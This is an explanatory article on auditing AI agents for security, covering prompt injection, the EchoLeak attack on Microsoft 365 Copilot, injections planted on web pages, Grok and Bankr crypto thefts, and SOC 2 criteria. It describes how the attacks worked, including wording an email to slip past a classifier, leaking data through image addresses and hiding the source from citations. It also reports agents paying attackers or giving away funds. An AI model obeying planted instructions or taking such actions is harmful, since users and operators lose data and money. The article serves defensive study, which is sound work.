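# Security audits of AI agents: adversarial testing, prompt-injection filters and limits on agent actions

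## AI agents, prompt injection and security audits

A security audit of an AI agent independently examines whether the agent withstands deliberate attacks and stays within the authority its operator has given it. An AI agent uses a language model, a program that generates text, to choose actions and carry them out through tools in pursuit of a goal that someone else has set. Companies use agents to write software, browse the web and answer customers. A chatbot that falls for an attacker's trick produces a bad answer, whereas an agent may send an email, change a record or pay out money. An audit therefore has to cover the agent's actions and permissions as well as the text it writes.

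The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Its working description is a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed tasks for a user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the mechanism, defining an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for instance by calling a function the model has selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. NIST's description is more useful for security because attackers exploit this mechanism.

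### The agent loop

A shop might run a customer-service agent that reads emails and order records and can issue refunds. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else, the shop tells the agent to be polite, follow the returns policy, and refund up to £50 without asking anyone. The shop also gives the agent a list of tools with a description of each.

A customer emails to say that her kettle arrived broken. The agent's software combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the email into one text and sends it to the model. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a function outside the model. Here, the function is the order look-up. The software runs it and adds the order record to the text. The model then requests the refund tool, with an order number and an amount. The software makes the payment and adds the confirmation to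 the text. The model writes a reply to the customer, and the loop ends.

The model only produces text requesting a refund, and ordinary software makes the payment. A programmer can place a check between the request and the payment. If the check does not depend on the model's judgement, the model's output cannot override it.

Commercial agents work in the same way. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the software appends tool calls and the model's reasoning to the initial prompt and queries the model again, until the model signals that it has finished (InfoQ, 2026). The prompt grows as the exchange continues, and according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to exhaust the context window (the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call). Long exchanges are also a security problem, because each tool result may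 contain text that a stranger wrote, and an agent may process many such results before anyone looks at what it is doing.

### Instructions and data in the same stream

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides the text that reaches the model into the trusted prompt, which the system's designer writes, and untrusted data, which comes from outside and includes retrieved documents, web pages and tool call results. In the shop's case, the system prompt is trusted and the customer's email is not. The order record is harder to classify because it comes from the shop's own database but may contain a delivery note that a customer typed.

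Developers mark these divisions with labels for the system, the user and the tools, and some train their models to rank instructions accordingly. The labels do not guarantee that a model will keep these sources apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives everything as one continuous stream of tokens, and its experiments indicate that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

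Prompt injection takes advantage of this with text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system treats that line as an instruction even though the recruiter meant the CV as data.

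Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack familiar to web developers. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for nearly thirty years attackers have typed fragments of it into search boxes and login forms. If a program pastes that text directly into its own query, the database runs the whole query as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query in advance and pass the visitor's text separately as a value, so the database engine cannot interpret it as an instruction.

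David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that no such remedy exists for prompt injection and that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect one. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prefer instructions over instruction-like text in the data, mark the data as data, or try to detect injection attempts. All of these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks, and he concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as completely as they can SQL injection.

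This argument is based on how models work and is not a proof, and David C words it cautiously ("very possible", "a good chance"). The measurements by Ye and colleagues support it because they show the confusion inside the models themselves, not only in their answers. But the argument is about the model, and the software around it can still distinguish a refund request from an email and refuse the request.

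David C draws much the same conclusion. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The shop's agent fits this description because it can issue refunds, the customer cannot, and the customer decides what the agent reads. The worst outcome of an injection is then whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He therefore advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed rules that do not use a language model, than on keeping malicious text away from the model. If the remaining risk is too high for the business, he adds, a language model may be the wrong tool.

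### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives a harmless example in which someone tells a translation app to ignore its directions and return a joke sentence instead of a translation. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software security foundation OWASP, describes a scenario closer to the shop's, in which an attacker tells a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data and send emails.

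An indirect injection sits in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, like the hidden line in the CV. Greshake, Endres, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had assumed that the person prompting the model was the user. The paper showed that an attacker with no access to an application could plant text where the application was likely to retrieve it, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service and on code-completion tools. The user is often the victim, as NIST points out, and may never see the text that caused the harm.

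The shop faces both kinds of injection. A customer who tells the agent in a chat window to forget the £50 ceiling is attempting a direct injection. The injection is indirect if an employee asks the agent to work through the day's returns and one delivery note contains instructions addressed to the agent. Anyone who can place an order or send an email can attempt an indirect injection, without an account on the shop's systems or any contact with the employee.

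A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore restrictions set by its developer or operator. For example, if a shop forbids its assistant to discuss politics and a customer coaxes it into predicting the winner of an election, the customer has jailbroken it, even though nobody has lost anything.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection* (2025), says it is. Willison (2024), a software developer who has written extensively on the subject, insists that the two are different, and IBM also distinguishes them. NIST classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the user but notes that an indirect injection can also use one.

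Willison's distinction matters for an audit because jailbreak tests typically measure whether a model will produce content it ought to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Issuing refunds, however, is the agent's job, and a fraudulent refund request looks much like an honest one. A model that refused every harmful question in a test could still pay the wrong person, so a vendor's good jailbreak results do not resolve the shop's main worry.

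### What an audit examines

An audit checks for evidence that an organisation does what it says it does. Auditors examine one control at a time. A control is a safeguard or procedure that the organisation claims to operate and an auditor can check, such as "the agent cannot refund more than £50 unless an employee approves" or "an outside firm attacks the agent every quarter".

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists several forms of evidence: approved procedures, system configurations, activity logs, demonstrations, test results, records of repairs and monitoring reports. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent it in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The company is behind AIUC-1, an audit standard for AI agents, and discloses a commercial interest in the spread of such audits. Its terms are clear enough to use,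 but they are a proposal and not an agreed set.

Every audit has a scope, which defines what its findings apply to. For an agent, the scope can include the model and its version, the system prompt, the tools, the agent's credentials and permissions, and the points at which a person must approve an action. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. For example, a report on the model would be the same for two shops that use it in their refund agents, even if one shop caps refunds at £50 and the other sets no limit.

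An audit may result in an attestation or a certification. An attestation is an accountant's formal opinion on an organisation's claims about its controls, as in a SOC 2 report, which software companies commonly show to their customers. A certification is a certifying body's statement that a system or organisation meets the criteria of a standard, so a reader has to know those criteria to judge how much the certificate shows. Neither document guarantees that the agent is safe or relieves the shop of responsibility for what the agent does.

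Auditors make an important distinction between whether a control is suitably designed and whether it operates effectively. AIUC's submission illustrates this with an unauthorised refund. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within its assigned limits. To show that the control is in place, the company produces the settings that authorise each tool, the transaction limits and the records of past tool calls. To find out whether the control works, an independent tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions. The auditor then records the pass criteria, the tester's findings, the company's repairs and the result of the retest.

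Evidence of an agent's settings can conflict with evidence of its behaviour. A setting may limit refunds to £50 while the agent splits a £200 refund into four payments, and a screenshot of the setting would not reveal this. The Frontier Model Forum says in its report on third-party assessments of advanced models that documents represent the intended design and give limited insight into how a system performs under stress. The Forum distinguishes assessors who repeat a developer's tests or review the method from those who attack the system with methods they choose themselves. Checking the developer's tests can expose errors in them but is much less likely to reveal an attack the developer never thought of.

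Even a hard test captures a model's weaknesses at only one moment, as NIST observes, and may understate what an attacker with more time, money or luck would find. A new model version or tool can make a recent result obsolete.

### How testers measure an attack

Testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would is called red-teaming, and its results usually come as a percentage.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker succeeds. If testers make 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeed once in each, the rate is 1% when measured by attempt and 100% when measured by scenario.

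A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that testers wrote before they saw the defence. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing versions of a system, but a high score may only mean that the defence blocks those particular attacks.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how a particular defence behaves and revises the attack in response. The success rate depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so a low rate is weak evidence that the defence works unless the report also describes how hard the attackers tried.

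Ye and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that human attackers and adaptive methods routinely achieve success rates approaching 100% against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. A high score on a static benchmark may therefore give an auditor little evidence that a filter works.

Three requirements in AIUC-1 are directly relevant to the shop's agent. The first is third-party testing of adversarial robustness, which is how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it fail. The second is real-time input filtering, in which a rule or classifier inspects the customer's email before the model processes it and can block or flag the email. The third is preventing unauthorised agent actions. The shop might do this by installing software that rejects any refund above the agent's limit, even if the email has led the model to request one.

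## The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

In early 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the startup Aim Security, showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data. Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, already had an input filter at the time. Aim Labs named the weakness EchoLeak. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything.

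Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that EchoLeak is the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. That claim is fairly narrow, since Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of data thefts already seen in a dozen products. In the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains that EchoLeak differs from earlier attacks, in which the user had to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or the attacker could extract only certain data.

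### Discovery, severity and repair

Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman, and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May. It finished the repair that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw was disclosed on 11 June. Because Microsoft made the change on its own servers, customers had nothing to install. Gruss said the repair took five months, which he considered very long, and blamed the delay partly on the flaw's novelty.

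EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives two severity scores out of 10: 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. Both scores are for an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could tamper with some information.

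Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists "No" under "Exploited", and three days after disclosure the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Ravia writes that Aim knows of no affected customer. None of these statements explains how anyone checked. Still, no evidence of a victim has emerged, so EchoLeak counts as a research demonstration against a live product, not a known theft.

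### Where the safeguards failed

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, but they can add untrusted content to the mailbox by emailing the employee. The researchers wrote an email that Copilot was likely to retrieve for many everyday questions, then waited for an employee to ask one.

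Excluding outside email from answers about internal matters would have stopped the attack but made the assistant less useful. It is unclear whether customers could have done this themselves. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* mentions an option to make Copilot ignore external email, while Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. An auditor could reasonably fault a customer for not using a setting that worked, but if no such setting existed, the customer depended entirely on Microsoft.

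Microsoft's injection classifier was supposed to stop malicious text before it reached the model. The researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to its human recipient. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of good examples for training such classifiers, and considers an email like this one difficult but not impossible to detect. However, colleagues and suppliers routinely send each other instructions, and a filter strict enough to flag every one of them would block a lot of legitimate mail.

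Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, including documents and chat history. The access rules worked as Microsoft intended, and Copilot opened nothing that was off limits to the employee. But a stranger's email could direct how Copilot used that access. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation", and it is the confused deputy problem that David C describes.

Narrower access would have reduced, but not eliminated, what an attacker could steal. Separating internal from external sources would have reduced the risk further. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, proposes that an assistant draw each answer from either internal or external material and combine the two only when the user explicitly asks. Under that rule, the email could still have reached the model, but the model would not have had internal documents alongside it for an attacker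 to steal.

Finally, the attackers had to get the data out of the company. Copilot could not send emails by itself, so they used an image in its answer. A chat window that displays an image from the web automatically requests it from the image's address, and that address can contain stolen text. Microsoft had two defences against this. One removed external links from Copilot's answers but missed some valid ways of writing them. The other, a content security policy, allowed the page to load material only from approved domains. One approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, so it could relay the data to the attackers.

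Fully closing the outbound channel would have stopped the theft even after the model had followed the email's instructions. Microsoft could have blocked remote images, or allowed them only from services that do not relay requests. These are conventional web-security measures, and a tester can check them without predicting how an attacker will word an email. An auditor who only listed Copilot's tools might have missed this channel, because the data leaked when Copilot displayed an answer, not through a tool for sending messages.

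The researchers also got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of the sources it cited, so the employee would have had no obvious way to trace the leak. If separate software recorded which documents entered each prompt, regardless of what the model wrote, an investigator could still find the email.

Reddy and Gujral tabulate eight safeguards against the stages of the attack. They expect strict domain lists, a controlled relay for images and human approval to stop the zero-click leak, and expect filters on the format of answers to fail. These entries are best read as hypotheses to test, because Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that they ran no experiments, although one passage refers to "our tests". The table also marks the separation of internal and external sources as insufficient, while the text argues that EchoLeak "fails by design" if unknown senders' emails never inform answers about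 internal projects.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, whereas an injection filter only makes a successful injection less likely.

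The shop's customer-service agent has the same combination, so a malicious email might get it to copy another customer's address from the order records into its reply. The shop could reduce this risk by limiting the look-up tool to the sender's own orders.

That change would not protect the shop's money. A fraudulent refund requires only untrusted content and the power to pay, not private data. The trifecta is a useful test for data theft, but an agent that passes it can still be unsafe to trust with payments.

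### Injections on the public web

EchoLeak showed that an attack was possible, but not how often criminals attempt one. In April 2026 Google published a study of prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used a Gemini model to judge each passage's intent and whether it looked out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection.

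Many of the genuine injections were harmless too. Some site owners had hidden jokes for AI assistants or asked them to add context to a summary. Others promoted their businesses or tried to keep agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and found little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

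Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure measures text planted on web pages, not how many agents read or obeyed it. The archive also excludes most social media and all private email. The search for typical phrases would probably have missed the EchoLeak email anyway, since it was worded to avoid any mention of AI.

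The study is stronger evidence that people are experimenting with these attacks than that they are succeeding, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Other security companies have also found injections on live pages. Forcepoint published its findings in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, and Palo Alto Networks published its own in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*. Criminals were developing tools for these attacks by August, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

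SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a criminal campaign from July 2026. The security company Zscaler found a website that offered a fake programming library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there is no proof that any agent paid.

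Zscaler then gave a test agent browsing and payment tools in an isolated environment and tried it with 26 language models. Four made the payment, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A Zscaler research director suspects the attacker asked for only $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a limit on each payment is not enough, and an operator also needs to control who receives the money and how much the agent spends in total.

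### Confirmed losses in 2026

Headlines often fail to distinguish demonstrated attacks from actual thefts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public database of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. An entry from April is titled *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (OECD, 2026), but it describes vulnerabilities that the firm Capsule Security discovered in Copilot Studio and Agentforce, two platforms for building agents. Both vendors have patched them. Gruss had named Agentforce as a possible target ten months earlier. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days. These findings are evidence of weaknesses, but they do not establish that criminals stole anything.

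The clearest loss came in May 2026 and involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted there. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. An attacker posted a message in Morse code, Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr treated the reply as an order to transfer three billion tokens. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's team confirmed the cause in a statement that appears in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

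The final loss was smaller, because 80% of the funds had come back, according to a Bankr developer cited in The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a Russian news report. Bankr had previously blocked commands from Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but left the block out of the latest version of its agent. A certificate based on the older version would therefore have described a safeguard that the latest version lacked.

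Reports of a second Bankr theft later that month are less reliable. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* puts the loss at $170,000 or more from 14 wallets and says Bankr promised full compensation. But it attributes the theft to the same Morse code trick as the first and gives a similar sum, so it may conflate the two incidents. Its explanation of the cause is a quote from Bankr's own bot.

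An agent can also lose money without an attack. In February an automated trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger its entire holding of one cryptocurrency, worth $441,000, after he asked for a small donation. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) classifies this as a malfunction rather than prompt injection. An injection filter would not have helped because the request was not malicious, but a cap on transfers enforced outside the model would have limited the loss.

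## The SOC 2 report: what a general software audit tests

A cap on payments protects a company that buys an agent only if the cap exists and works, and the company can rarely inspect the vendor's software to check. Suppose the shop rents its refund agent from a software vendor, which runs the agent on its own servers and buys the language model from a third company. Before signing, the shop would probably ask for the vendor's SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls. According to *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a guide from the compliance company Nexurion, most large buyers want to see such a report before they agree to a contract.

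SOC 2 predates AI agents and mainly tests whether a vendor runs its systems in an orderly way. That matters for an agent too, but a vendor can get a clean report without anyone having tried to trick its agent.

### How the examination works

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports. Licensed accounting firms carry out the examinations and sign the reports. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) covers five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Almost every report includes security, and the vendor decides which of the others to add. Processing integrity, which is optional, concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, so it is the area most relevant to a wrongful refund.

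The vendor also describes its own system and chooses its own controls. The criteria state outcomes but, as Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, they do not define the controls a company must use to reach them. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) acknowledges that applying the criteria takes judgement, and lists "points of focus" under each one to help. A vendor need not address every point. The accounting firm Baker Tilly explains in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* that the vendor and the auditor should decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion itself. Two vendors with very different safeguards can therefore both receive a favourable opinion.

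The examination covers only what the vendor includes in its system description. If the vendor describes its "customer support platform" but leaves out a newly launched refund agent, the auditor's opinion does not cover the agent. The description may also list controls that the customer has to operate. For example, the vendor might assume that each shop sets its own refund ceiling. A shop that never set one would then have no ceiling, and the auditor would not be at fault.

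A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months. If the vendor claims to review staff access every quarter, a Type I auditor can confirm that the procedure is in place. A Type II auditor asks for the record of each review in the period and reports any that the vendor missed. Nexurion advises many companies to go straight to Type II, and the shop should also prefer a Type II report because it contains evidence of what the vendor did.

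A SOC 2 audit results in an opinion rather than a pass or fail, and an auditor can list lapses and still give a favourable opinion. The shop therefore needs to read the tests and their results as well as the opinion. Even a report with no lapses offers only what the AICPA calls reasonable assurance, and it covers a past period, so a report on the year to June contains no evidence about the agent that the vendor released in July.

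### Access to the system (CC6)

The AICPA numbers its security criteria CC1 to CC9. CC6 covers who and what can log in to the vendor's systems, what each account can do, and how the vendor withdraws access. The points of focus revised in 2022 include ending remote employees' access immediately when they leave, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*.

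At the refund agent's vendor, the auditor would select some accounts from a list of staff accounts and check that each was approved. The agent also has an account, with a key that lets its software call the payment service. The auditor could compare the key's permissions with what a manager approved, and check that an agent working for one shop cannot open another shop's orders. Under CC6.3, the vendor should consider least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires, and segregation of duties, which stops one person from both requesting and approving a payment. An auditor could reasonably ask the vendor why a single agent does both.

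Clean results would give the shop good reason to believe that a stranger or a former employee cannot log in and issue refunds. But a stranger could get a refund without logging in, by sending an email that gets the agent to refund £45 for a kettle nobody bought. The agent would make the payment with its own key and within its own permissions. The shop would lose the money even though every access control had worked, as Copilot's did during the EchoLeak attack.

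### Monitoring and incident response (CC7)

CC7.2 requires the vendor to monitor its systems for anomalies that suggest malicious acts, natural disasters or errors. The next criteria cover how the vendor assesses, contains and recovers from incidents. The auditor would inspect the vendor's alert settings, trace how staff responded to a sample of alerts, and ask for the incident plan and any record of rehearsing it.

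This evidence can show that staff respond to alerts, but a false refund might never trigger one. Security teams commonly set alerts for repeated failed logins, malicious software or unusual network traffic, and a refund caused by prompt injection involves none of these. The vendor would need an alert for the agent's behaviour, such as several refunds to the same card or a sudden rise in the hourly refund total. The word "anomalies" is broad enough to cover both kinds of activity, but the vendor decides what to monitor.

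Staff also have to recognise the problem as an incident. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) notes that an agent might make an unauthorised transaction without causing a reportable data breach. It advises companies to decide in advance when to call lawyers, what evidence to keep and whether to suspend the system. A vendor whose incident plan covers only stolen data could satisfy an auditor and still leave the agent running while its staff decide who is responsible.

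In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) drew a related distinction in voluntary incident practices, published mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI is the source of what the agencies call a "control incident", in which it takes significant actions that nobody instructed. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, since an attacker gave the instruction. A £45 refund caused by a malicious email would therefore fall into a different category from one the agent made up by itself. The shop loses the same amount either way, so the vendor's plan needs to cover both.

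### Changes to the software (CC8)

CC8's single criterion requires the vendor to authorise, test, approve and document changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. Suppose the vendor's customers complain that the agent is too strict. An employee adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to accept a description of the damage without asking for a photograph. A colleague reviews the line, the team tests it on 50 old emails, a manager approves it, and the vendor releases it.

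Months later, the auditor selects this change from the year's list and finds the request, the review, the test results and the approval, all dated before the release. Nobody approved or tested their own work, a rule that Wolf & Company's guide stresses. But the 50 test emails all came from honest customers, and no one tried an email written to exploit the new line, which made the agent easier to deceive. The auditor has good evidence that the process was orderly, but very little about how the agent reacts to an attacker.

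The auditor selects changes from a list that vendors often draw from the system that stores their program code. If staff edit the prompt on a settings page instead, the change may not be on the list for the auditor to select. The same applies to changes to tool descriptions and the model version. The shop could ask the vendor whether its change procedure covers all three.

### Suppliers (CC9)

CC9.2 requires the vendor to assess and manage risks from its suppliers, including the company that provides the refund agent's model. The auditor would look for a list of suppliers, a risk assessment for each important one, the contracts, and evidence that someone at the vendor read the suppliers' audit reports.

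Accountants call a supplier a "subservice organisation" if the vendor's own controls depend on controls that the supplier operates. KSM, an accounting firm, describes this definition as very subjective. If the model provider counts as one, the vendor can include the provider's controls in the examination or carve them out. With a carve-out, the report names the controls that the vendor expects the provider to operate, but the auditor does not test them. The shop would have to look for them in the provider's own report, which may cover data centres and staff access but not how the model handles an instruction hidden in an email.

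Model providers also release new versions often. Legal 500 warns that a vendor may substitute a new model, or give an application access to more customer data, and that existing contracts may not give the customer adequate notice or a meaningful right to assess the change. A careful vendor could review its provider in January, file the paperwork that satisfies CC9.2, and be running a different model by March. The agent may then resist prompt injection better or worse than before, and the vendor could not tell which from the January review.

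### Penetration testing as an option (CC4.1)

None of the evidence so far requires anyone to attack the system. The conventional way to test a system by attacking it is a penetration test, in which the vendor hires specialists to break in. After agreeing on targets and dates with the vendor, the specialists map the services reachable from the internet, look for weaknesses such as outdated software or faulty permission checks, and try to exploit what they find. They rate each weakness by severity and usually test again after the vendor has made repairs.

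SOC 2 does not require penetration testing. Its criterion CC4.1 requires a company to carry out "ongoing and/or separate evaluations" of whether its controls are present and functioning. A point of focus under that criterion lists penetration testing, internal audits and other assessments as kinds of evaluation that management may use. Many vendors hire a penetration tester anyway because their customers ask for it.

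If the refund agent's vendor lists an annual penetration test among its controls, the auditor reads the tester's report and checks its date and whether the serious findings were fixed, but does not repeat the attack. Good results would show that outsiders had tried to break in through the login page and the connections to the shops' systems, and perhaps to read one shop's orders from another shop's account.

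A conventional test can also uncover weaknesses that matter for an agent, such as the outbound channel in EchoLeak. But if the scope doesn't include the agent, the testers might never send it a malicious email. The phrase "annual web application penetration test" in a SOC 2 report doesn't show whether the agent was included, so the shop should ask for the scope.

### Why agents strain these methods

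Auditors can learn a lot from one test of ordinary software. If the payment program rejects a refund of £51 today, it will reject one tomorrow unless someone changes the program, and CC8 covers changes. But a language model may respond differently to the same email a second time. Sensiba, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in agent audits, warns that security teams now have to approve systems that "behave differently on every run".

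This affects how much testing is enough. Suppose a particular malicious email works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. A tester who sends it 25 times has a 78% chance (0.99^25) of never seeing it work, and would have to send it 299 times for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who samples 25 of the year's software changes. But missing approvals on 1% of changes rarely do much harm, because the employees who forget them are not looking for a gap to exploit, whereas an attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

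Penetration testers and automated scanners also rely heavily on catalogues of known flaws. A scanner can compare the vendor's software with a list of vulnerable versions, and the vendor can install the patch. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the AICPA added a point of focus on identifying, testing and installing patches. But EchoLeak's entry in the public catalogue describes one flaw in one product, so it does not help a scanner recognise the next persuasive email. An attacker can word the same request in too many ways for a patch to block them all.

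Stolen credentials leave traces that security staff know to look for, such as a login from a new country or at a strange hour. A deceived agent uses its usual account and server, and its log shows a permitted action. To tell a fraudulent refund from a proper one, an investigator needs the email that led to it, the order record and the agent's sequence of tool calls. A vendor that logs only "refund issued, £45" may comply with its own logging policy and still be unable to reconstruct what happened.

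### The case for the existing criteria

The criteria do not prescribe controls, so a vendor can list controls written for agents. It could state that an outside firm attacks the agent every quarter, that software rejects refunds above the ceiling, and that an employee approves any second refund to the same customer. The auditor would then test each of these controls. Baker Tilly takes this approach in its AI guidance, which treats the Trust Services Criteria, and the general internal control framework they are based on, as the foundation for handling AI risks in SOC 2. The firm sells these examinations, but its reading of the criteria is sound. The criteria also require a company to assess its risks, and an auditor could question a company that leaves prompt injection out of its risk assessment for a refund agent.

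Much agent security is ordinary access control. An auditor who knows nothing about language models can test under CC6 whether the shop's look-up tool opens only the sender's orders. Change management matters too, because a release procedure that checked for old safeguards should have caught the block that Bankr left out of its new version. A vendor can bring agent-specific risks into SOC 2's scope, so *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* overstates the point when it argues that they fall outside it.

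The existing SOC 2 criteria are broad enough for a good agent audit, but the vendor decides whether its controls include attacks on its own agent. Including a difficult control gives the auditor something to find fault with, and a vendor that never promises to attack its agent cannot fail a test of that promise. Auditors have limited reason to push for such controls because they compete for repeat business. The AICPA's own magazine, the *Journal of Accountancy*, has reported warnings from accountants that a drive for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. A SOC 2 report on its own therefore does not show that the agent was audited well. The shop has to check the report's list of controls and tests for an attack on the agent and a limit on the agent's payments.

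### The AICPA's proposals in 2026

The SOC 2 criteria in force in 2026 dated from 2017, and a 2022 revision changed only their points of focus. In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft of new criteria. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft adds points of focus on prompt manipulation, model monitoring, AI governance, data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data) and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA also proposes to merge overlapping criteria and add requirements where it sees a need for more attention.

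Naming prompt manipulation would make it harder for a vendor and its auditor to overlook the subject. But if the AICPA keeps its present approach to points of focus, a vendor will be able to meet the criterion without addressing this one, and Umesh's account does not indicate that the draft requires adversarial testing of agents.

The AICPA is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although vendors may adopt them earlier. A shop that chooses a refund agent in 2027 will probably see reports based on the old criteria. In November the AICPA also began consulting on how vendors describe their systems, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). That consultation could matter as much for agents, because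 an auditor's opinion does not cover an agent that the vendor leaves out of its description.

The AICPA has partnered with AIUC on a separate certification for AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

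## AIUC-1: an audit standard written for AI agents

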